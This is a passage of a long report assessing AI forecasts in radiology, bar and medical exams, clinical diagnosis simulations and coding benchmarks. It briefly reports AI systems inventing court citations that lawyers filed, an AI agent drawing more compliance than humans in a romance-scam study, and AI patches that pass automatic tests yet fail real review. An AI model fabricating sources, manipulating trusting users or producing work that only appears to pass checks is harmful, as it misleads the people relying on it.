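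Emotional attachment does not depend on deception either. In the 1960s, people attributed human qualities to ELIZA even though they knew it was a program. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defined and detected attachment, and it excludes apps designed as companions, where attachment is presumably much more common.

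Passing as human matters most directly in fraud. Jones and Bergen warn that "counterfeit people", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, might displace real relationships or manipulate those who trust them. Bergen's examples include bots that persuade people to hand over their social security numbers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gives some reason for concern. Participants chatted over a week with human operators and with an AI agent, without being told which was which. At the end, 46% complied with a harmless request from the AI, and 18% complied with one from the humans.

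National fraud figures do not yet show a sudden jump. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, up from about $2.7 billion in 2023, according to the Federal Trade Commission. These totals include every kind of impersonation, with or without AI, and many victims never report their losses, so a large shift from human scammers to automated ones could go unnoticed. The totals also predate the models of 2026. The predicted wave of conversational fraud therefore *cannot yet be judged*. The wider upheaval *came in another form*, with chatbots entering daily life mainly as tools that people knowingly consult.

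### Whether people say that machines think

Turing's second prediction was wrong about the year 2000, but everyday language has since moved much closer to it. OpenAI sold a model called "GPT-5 Thinking" in 2025, and users commonly say that a chatbot is thinking while they wait for an answer. Many of them would not defend the word if pressed, just as people who say that a slow computer is thinking don't mean it literally.

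Surveys have asked more often about experience than about thought. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that 67% of 300 Americans attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey in which the median member of the American public gave a 5% chance that any AI system with subjective experience existed by 2024. The median AI researcher gave 1%. Both surveys can be right, since someone who gives a 5% chance does attribute some possibility. Together they suggest that most people don't rule the idea out and that few believe it. Neither survey shows whether people believe AI can think, because someone can hold that a machine reasons without feeling anything.

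Informed people still disagree about AI consciousness in late 2026. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, said that evidence of sophisticated cognition in AI systems, and potentially of consciousness, was growing quickly. He expected many researchers, perhaps most, to consider such systems serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and must stay that way. Both men work for companies that sell AI, so neither is neutral.

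People's vocabulary changed later than Turing predicted, and their opinions less. Someone who says that a machine is thinking will now be understood, and often not challenged, but someone who means it literally should still expect an argument. Suleyman's objection is close to the one Jefferson made in 1949, which Turing had expected most people to give up once a machine could converse competently.

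## Reading medical scans as well as radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. Hinton was a pioneer of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get a lot more experience. "It might be ten years," he added, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Some later accounts mention only the five years, but *Is the Singularity Near* gives this fuller wording, which allowed until 2026.

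The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans better than people from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and what regulators allow. The advice still had some logic, because a radiology residency often lasts five or six years. A doctor who started in 2016 would have finished at about the time Hinton expected machines to become better than people at reading scans.

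Hinton has since revised both parts. In an email to the New York Times, he wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (Lohr 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called his 2016 claim a bad prediction and explained that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and never talked to people. He still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few tricky ones. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also said his timeline was too short by about a factor of three, which would move the five-year date to around 2031.

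### From CheXNet to screening trials

AI seemed to reach this milestone as early as 2017, when researchers at Stanford released CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. On a test of 420 X-rays, it detected pneumonia more accurately than four radiologists did on average. Neither CheXNet nor the radiologists had the patients' histories or earlier scans, which radiologists normally use. Many commercial products followed. As of early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three quarters for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*.

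Good test results had misled people about such software before. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) describes one case, computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms (breast X-rays). In early trials, doctors who used it were more accurate than those who didn't. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying radiologists an extra $7 per screening mammogram to use it. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer.

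One explanation is that doctors relied too much on the software. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw its prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts caught 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt showed no cancer.

The best evidence that newer systems help in practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists read every mammogram for half the women, as is standard there. For the other half, AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest score and one read the rest. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so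 the reduction in readings apparently did not cause more missed cancers.

Most of that saving came from dropping the second reader. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so a hospital there could save as much work only if AI read some mammograms without any radiologist.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers ran a commercial AI system on 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only those the AI rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Two radiologists normally read each examination in this programme, so a 70% cut leaves an average of 0.6 readings per examination, and at least 40% of examinations would have had no human reader. The result is promising, but the AI's ratings did not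 affect any patient's care, and the mammography software of the 1990s had also looked good before clinics adopted it.

### Why accuracy falls at new hospitals

A tool's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, according to Mousa. A neural network learns whatever patterns in its training scans go with a diagnosis, even if they have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose one hospital uses a portable scanner mainly for its sickest patients. The network may learn to associate that scanner's images with pneumonia, which raises its score there but causes false alarms at a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone. Testing at several hospitals would reveal this, yet 38% of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites had data from only one.

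Training data also tend to be too clean. Developers usually leave out scans that are blurry, dark or oddly angled, and keep those with a clear diagnosis, which doctors already read well. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because the metal leaves bright streaks in the image.

Most tools also look for a single finding in one type of scan, such as nodules in a chest CT (a detailed scan built from many X-rays). Developers need many scans that experts have labelled for that finding to train each tool, and these exist mainly for common conditions. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of US scans. A radiologist who wanted AI help with even a modest part of a day's work would have to switch between dozens of models, and would get a list of separate answers instead of one description of the image.

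So Hinton's prediction came true early for some individual findings, at least on test images. But reading a scan as well as a radiologist takes more than beating radiologists on a list of separate questions, because a radiologist who checks a chest CT for a blood clot should also notice an unexpected tumour.

### Radiologists, pay and scans since 2016

The number of US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Herpfer named no dataset, but the figure is plausible. *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* (AuntMinnie) reports that a Yale team counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of just under 10% per decade. Most of that growth only kept up with the population. Medicare's enrolment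 records suggest a faster rise, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, or 17% in nine years (Imaging Technology News, 2024).

Hospitals did not follow the advice about training either. The Yale team found that residency positions rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. But a doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, so the predictions may have made the later shortage of radiologists slightly worse.

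The average pay of $571,000 in 2025 comes from a Medscape survey that included only about 177 radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Mousa gives an earlier figure of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 average, while consumer prices rose by about a third over those years. Pay has gone up, and it is arguably a better test of Hinton's advice than headcount. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* points out that artificial limits on the supply of radiologists could hide a fall in demand, which would then reduce wages instead of numbers.

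Scan volume at about 170 US practice sites rose by about 31% between 2018 and early 2024, according to a study of more than 46 million examinations described in Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*. This is not a national count. The number of radiologists at these sites rose by nearly 24%, and the average number of examinations each radiologist read per day hardly changed, from 49.1 to 49.4.

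That flat average suggests that AI tools, which had been on sale for years by 2024, had not made reading much faster. Radiologists may still have become modestly faster, because CT and MRI scans, which take longer to read than simple X-rays, have become more common. The average also hides large differences between radiologists, with the busiest quarter going from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9.

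### How much time free reading would save

Suppose reading takes a share $p$ of a radiologist's working time and AI makes it $s$ times faster. Work that used to take one hour now takes $(1-p)+p/s$ hours, so output per hour is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

As $s$ grows, this approaches a ceiling of $1/(1-p)$, because the radiologist's other work becomes the bottleneck.

Mousa puts $p$ at 36%, a figure from *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013). A trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area in autumn 2012, for about 154 hours in total. They spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that they spent the rest supervising scans, deciding how staff should take them, performing image-guided procedures, teaching, consulting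 other doctors and on personal time. If AI cut reading time to zero, an eight-hour day would still contain about five hours of other activities. The ceiling is therefore 1/0.64, or 1.56.

The Vancouver study covered fourteen radiologists on day shifts in Canadian hospitals, so it is a poor guide to the work of someone who reads scans from home all night. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) averaged its results with those of a second study and estimated that performing and interpreting scans makes up 66.7% of the job, a share that includes some hands-on procedures. At that share, AI could speed up the job by a factor of at most 3.0. He also tried a share of 80%, which raises the limit to 5.0.

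Even at the lowest of these ceilings, 1.56, the profession would have shrunk if AI had eliminated reading time. Demand rose by a factor of 1.31 in the six years to 2024, so hospitals would have needed 1.31/1.56, or 84%, of their earlier radiologist hours. With a ceiling of 3.0 they would have needed 44%. The other parts of the job therefore can't explain by themselves why hospitals hired more radiologists, and part of the reason is that AI hadn't come close to eliminating reading time.

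Growing demand can soon offset smaller time savings. A tool that cut the time spent reading scans by 20% would raise radiologists' output per hour by 8% if reading took 36% of their day, and by 15% if it took 66.7%. Demand growing at almost 5% a year would offset either gain within about three years.

Langlotz projects that AI could cut the hours radiologists need to work by 33% over five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He estimated how much time each kind of tool would save on each task and multiplied the effects together. For mammograms, he assumed that AI would handle half of them and that draft reports would save 20% of the time on the rest, which leaves about 40% of the original work. Many of the inputs are his judgement, because nobody has measured the effects.

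He concludes that job losses are unlikely because growth in scans will probably more than offset the savings in radiologists' hours. But he did not model that growth, and recent rates are too low to offset a 33% cut in hours. Scan volumes would have to rise by 49% in five years, or about 8% a year. If they rose by almost 5% a year, hospitals would still need about 15% fewer hours. His conclusion is more convincing if hospitals adopt the tools more slowly than in his model, which he thinks they probably will.

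### Whether faster reading creates more scans

When a service becomes cheaper or quicker, people may use more of it. Economists call demand elastic if use rises by a larger proportion than the price falls. If radiologists could read twice as many scans per hour, hospitals would need more radiologists only if the number of scans more than doubled.

Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans. The median wait for an X-ray report on patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments went digital. Doctors started ordering whole-body CT scans for many trauma patients, having previously reserved them for exceptional cases. Imaging per insured American rose by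 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change.

Hinton now offers the same explanation for AI, saying that "health care is elastic". He may be right, but faster reading can't explain much of the growth up to 2024, when the average radiologist was reading no more scans per day than before. AI might have contributed in another way, since manufacturers also use it to speed up scanners. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage are more obvious causes. Emergency doctors also order scans to save time or to protect themselves from lawsuits, according to Issue Number One's *AI Promised Productivity Gains for Radiologists. Reality Is Far More Complicated* (2026).

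### Sign-off, payment and liability

US rules also make it hard to remove the radiologist. The FDA requires the developer of a tool that assists doctors to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. A tool that works alone must also reliably reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few to meet this standard. Clinics may use it only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it stops and refers the patient to a specialist if the photograph is poor.

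Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that has to pay for that reading saves money only if AI makes the doctor faster. But Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each flagged spot is real.

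Liability is another obstacle. More than 38% of US radiologists have faced a malpractice suit, according to a 2024 survey that Issue Number One cites. Insurers worry that a faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed, and Mousa reports that policies now often exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR deals with this by promising to cover clinics for the program's errors if they follow the instructions.

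People disagree about what this implies for other jobs. Gans thinks radiology is informative because the job looked so exposed to AI and survived. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* replies that few other workers have as much legal protection as radiologists. It sampled ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had a billing code, which providers could use only in combination with human work. This argument is persuasive for unlicensed jobs, but it explains radiology itself less completely, because tools that fail at new hospitals would have struggled to replace anyone even without the rules.

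### The case that replacement is only late

Some hospital executives think the technology is already good enough. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," said Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes his remark and disputes it. MASAI and the Norwegian study give Katz's view some support for mammograms. But screening mammograms are unusually uniform and nearly all are normal, so they are among the easiest scans to hand over to AI.

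David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of New York City, made a narrower claim. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he said that when a low-risk patient has an essentially negative scan, AI reads it correctly 99.97% of the time, which is as good as a radiologist. Those scans have almost nothing to find, so a program that called every scan normal would do at least as well on them. That program would also miss every cancer, so the case for autonomous reading needs to include the rate of missed disease.

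New companies are also trying to build radiology practices around AI. Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that these "AI-native" practices claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. Claims from established vendors are still modest compared with Hinton's forecast. Rad AI says its software, which drafts part of the report, saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. If so, a radiologist can do nine hours' work in eight, a gain of 12.5%.

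The usual argument for keeping a doctor involved is that people and machines make different mistakes. Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. A radiologist would still catch some of the nodules the tool misses. But human review helps only if the radiologist overrules the tool at the right times. Smithsonian magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI's prediction was wrong. As tools improve, doctors will have fewer errors to catch and may find it harder to stay alert for them, so the argument for human review will probably weaken first for routine scans.

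Hinton's advice implied that the United States would have too many radiologists by 2026 at the latest. That effect *came smaller*, too small to detect in the number of radiologists or their pay. His claim that AI will eventually read nearly all scans *cannot yet be judged*. If he is right, the average number of scans per radiologist should start to climb, and Medicare will at some point have to decide whether to pay for scans that no doctor has read.

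## Passing bar and medical exams

Law graduates in most of the United States must pass a bar exam before they can practise. In December 2022, according to *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could not pass the multiple-choice part. Three months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the version that most states share. States set their own pass marks, and GPT-4's score was above even Arizona's high mark of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 outscored about nine in ten human candidates.

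In their 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind predicted that increasingly capable machines would take over much of the work of lawyers, doctors and other experts. In late March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks. In medicine, many people hoped that chatbots would become a "new front door" to healthcare and relieve overburdened clinics.

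### How the comparison group changed the percentile

The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it calculated its figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure roughly matched an unofficial chart based on the February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in 2021, they made up 426 of the 710 February candidates. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same score earns a much higher percentile in February.

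Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of several groups of candidates. He had to estimate the spread of scores for first-time candidates from official averages and New York's pass rate.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
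| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score below GPT-4 and about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 31 who pass with a lower score than GPT-4, out of 69 who pass:

$$\frac{62-31}{100-31} \approx 45\%$$

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the paper's own figure for a score of 300.)

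The researchers who ran the original test reject this recalculation, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But the right group for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers is people who passed the exam, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group.

Martínez also doubted the written score. The graders were lawyers with no training in marking bar exams. Instead of using an official marking guide, they compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from Maryland whose marks were unknown. Still, GPT-4 almost certainly passed. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 on the written half to reach 270. About 96% of first-time candidates score above 112, and the graders gave GPT-4 140.

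When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of questions right, almost exactly the original result. Its score was 70.9% when the prompt only asked it to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt began with several worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those two scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The way the questions were introduced would hardly affect a person's score, so a single percentile is a less stable measure of a model than of a person.

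### What an exam measures in a person and in a model

A bar exam takes 12 hours and can sample only a small part of what lawyers need to know and do. It works reasonably well for people because nearly all candidates have spent three years at law school, and all of them can do things the exam doesn't test, such as remembering last week's meeting, asking a confused client another question and ringing a colleague when they are stuck. The exam's construct validity as a measure of legal competence depends on people who have the tested skills also having the untested ones.

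People who know the law usually also have the other skills a lawyer needs, since the same years of study and practice produce both. A language model gets its legal knowledge from text and may not gain those other skills with it, just as Deep Blue was good at chess without having general intelligence.

On the 2021 exam that American plastic surgery residents take during their training, GPT-3.5 scored at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 residents and GPT-4 at the 97th, according to *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023). Nobody concluded that GPT-4 was a better plastic surgeon than 97% of them. A resident with that score has probably also spent a lot of time in operating theatres, and GPT-4 obviously had not. The skills a model lacks are harder to notice in law, where most of the work is reading and writing.

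The bar exam is an imperfect measure even for people. Martínez points out that it covers general principles instead of any particular state's law, and that lawyers' work does not consist of multiple-choice questions. He adds that GPT-4 has absorbed so much text that it is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open. That objection seems weaker, since the model still has that knowledge when it works on a real case.

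The written half of the bar exam is closer to legal practice than the multiple-choice half, and includes drafting documents from a file of materials. *Caveat Lector* (2024) calls GPT-4's performance "unquestionably impressive", partly because of this drafting, but argues that passing the exam once gives little insight into how a model would handle real legal problems. GPT-4 did much worse on the written half than on multiple choice, at least when compared with people who passed. Its overall score therefore made it look better than it was at the skills lawyers use most, although the written score is less reliable than the multiple-choice score.

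### Lawyers since GPT-4

Lawyers soon ran into a weakness that the bar exam had not tested. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The exam's multiple-choice questions require no citations, and candidates can write a good essay without naming a case, so a model that makes up cases can still pass.

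These cases became common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of them, had recorded more than 500 worldwide by November 2025. Many involved people representing themselves. Martínez had warned that inflated estimates of AI's legal ability might lead both lawyers and non-lawyers to rely on it when they shouldn't. That prediction came true, though the database can't show how many of these people were influenced by an exam score. It also leaves out invented citations that nobody caught.

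The cases show that lawyers were using the tools. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, 30% of respondents said they used AI in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Tech Brew (2024) said the legal field had "forged ahead" with AI research tools despite the mistakes.

The first figures after GPT-4 showed no sign of fewer legal jobs. The National Association for Law Placement reported that about 93% of the law school class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, a record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 865,000 lawyers' jobs in 2024 and projected that the number would grow by 4% over the next decade.

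These are lagging indicators, especially the hiring figure, because large firms recruit students about two years before they graduate. They made most of their offers to the class of 2024 before GPT-4 existed. The record is good evidence that firms did not withdraw offers or shrink quickly, but it is almost no evidence about what they will do with the models of 2026.

Licensing protects lawyers, as it does radiologists. Only a licensed lawyer can represent someone else in court, and judges punish the lawyer, not the software company, for a false citation. A firm that uses AI to draft a brief still has to pay someone to check it. But much legal work never reaches a court, and a client who wants a simple contract may skip the lawyer. Job losses could also appear first among paralegals and junior staff, most of whom are not included in the count of lawyers' jobs.

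Any displacement of lawyers in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than predicted, and too small to detect in these numbers. It is too early to judge the longer-term forecasts. The Susskinds expected gradual change, and Goldman Sachs estimated which tasks AI could automate, which is a weaker claim than predicting that lawyers would lose their jobs.

### Chatbots as a front door to healthcare

By 2024, one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, and language models were getting nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, worked with a different team to test whether the models' medical knowledge helps the people who consult them. Their trial circulated in 2025 as a preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and Nature Medicine published it in February 2026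 under a new title.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a response and named the conditions behind it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

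When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half the time. Participants chose the right response about 43% of the time, whether or not they used a chatbot.

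In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below 95%, often because people had left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those people never supplied the rest. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often failed to use it, and only about a third of final answers included it. A model typically suggested about two conditions, and 34% of all suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

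Some failures were caused by the models themselves. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) emphasises such errors, but judging by the numbers, poor communication seems to have mattered at least as much.

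Models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people would do when using them. The researchers picked 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark that matched their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenarios. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did not do well on the same scenarios as real people.

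The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may well produce better questions and clearer advice. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users. Their participants were also not ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more fully or less coherently. As for the hope that AI would become a front door to health care, widespread use *followed*. The benefit *came smaller* with the 2024 models, which made people no better at deciding what to do, and *cannot yet be judged* for current models.

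### Microsoft's simulated cases

Doctors do not wait for a patient to volunteer the right facts. They ask questions, order tests and revise their opinion as results come in. Microsoft tested an AI system on this process in a study that Science published in October 2026. The system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 emergency department records. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports these results:

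| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

For the journal cases, the physicians could consult textbooks and online references. They scored 22% without these resources, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), explains the method. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, which has the full case file, gives only the information that the question or test would reveal. If the real patient never had the test, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong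 one to order. A third model marks the final diagnosis.

MAI-DxO uses one language model to simulate a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model pursued antibiotics as the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel's questions covered hand sanitiser, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795. Across all the journal cases in the preprint, though, o3 alone scored 78.6% and the standard panel 81.9%, so most of the diagnostic skill came from the underlying model. The panel made a bigger difference to the average cost of tests, which fell from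 $7,850 to $4,735.

This is much stronger evidence than an exam score, because the system had to decide what information to gather. The comparison with doctors is less even than it looks, because the journal picks its cases for difficulty and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which are a fairer test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller lead in a separate study of emergency diagnosis, in which an OpenAI model was correct or close in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

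The simulated patient is the least realistic part of the test. The model holding the case file answers direct questions accurately and in clinical language, whereas real patients can forget when the pain started, misunderstand a question or leave out something embarrassing. In the Oxford trial, much of the models' advantage disappeared when people had to give them the information. MAI-DxO would probably lose less, because it asks its own questions, but nobody has measured how much.

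The journal cases also include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that never told anyone they were healthy would lose no marks for it, but in ordinary practice it would send many people for scans and biopsies they didn't need. The simulated patients also can't get better or worse, so the scores don't measure how well a system treats patients.

AI does not outperform clinicians in every simulation, either. In *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates psychiatric consultations, the strongest medical model scored 27 percentage points below trainees and 37 below experienced clinicians on objective measures of competence. The best models scored higher than the clinicians for expressed empathy, which few people would have predicted from exam results.

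We cannot yet judge whether AI will replace doctors. Hospitals might instead give MAI-DxO to doctors as an adviser, but that may waste much of its ability. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments. EconoTimes reports no start date.

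## Coding benchmarks and the work of programmers

Programmers need no licence and no insurer has to approve their work, so the rules that protect radiologists and lawyers from automation hardly apply to them. They also usually adopt new tools early. If a high benchmark score quickly leads to an economic effect in any field, it should in software.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the best-known benchmark for programming. Its tasks come from real repairs to open-source projects, which are programs whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. Epoch AI describes the procedure:

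1. The model receives the project's code as it stood before the repair, along with the report in which someone described the problem.
2. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The second set already passes and should still do so afterwards.

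In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of these are still flawed. A model gets credit for a task only if every test passes. OpenAI has since pointed out that programmers write such tests to check one particular repair, so a correct patch that works differently can fail.

Scores on SWE-bench rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the Verified tasks did not exist in 2023. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80% in November 2025. If a tenth of the tasks are flawed, the highest legitimate score is about 90%, so the benchmark could no longer separate the best models well. Newer tests have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI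 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What people expected

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. He expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do, at least for a while. That May he said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

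METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked experts in economics and machine learning how AI tools would affect experienced developers. Both groups predicted that tasks would take nearly 40% less time.

### The 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the work of 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to finish in an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

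Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. On a task that would take an hour without AI, a typical developer thought AI had cut the time to 48 minutes when it had raised it to 71.

The result applies to developers who already knew their code well and used the tools of early 2025. Someone new to a project might have gained much more from the same tools. METR (2025) suspected that the slowdown might not hold more widely, but considered the developers' poor estimates of their own speed a much more robust finding. Those poor estimates are a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers report how much time AI saves them.

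### Patches that pass the tests

Part of the explanation may be that passing SWE-bench's tests is easier than writing code a project would accept. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 patches written by AI. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 of the original human repairs without telling the maintainers which were which.

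The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some were only poor in style, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

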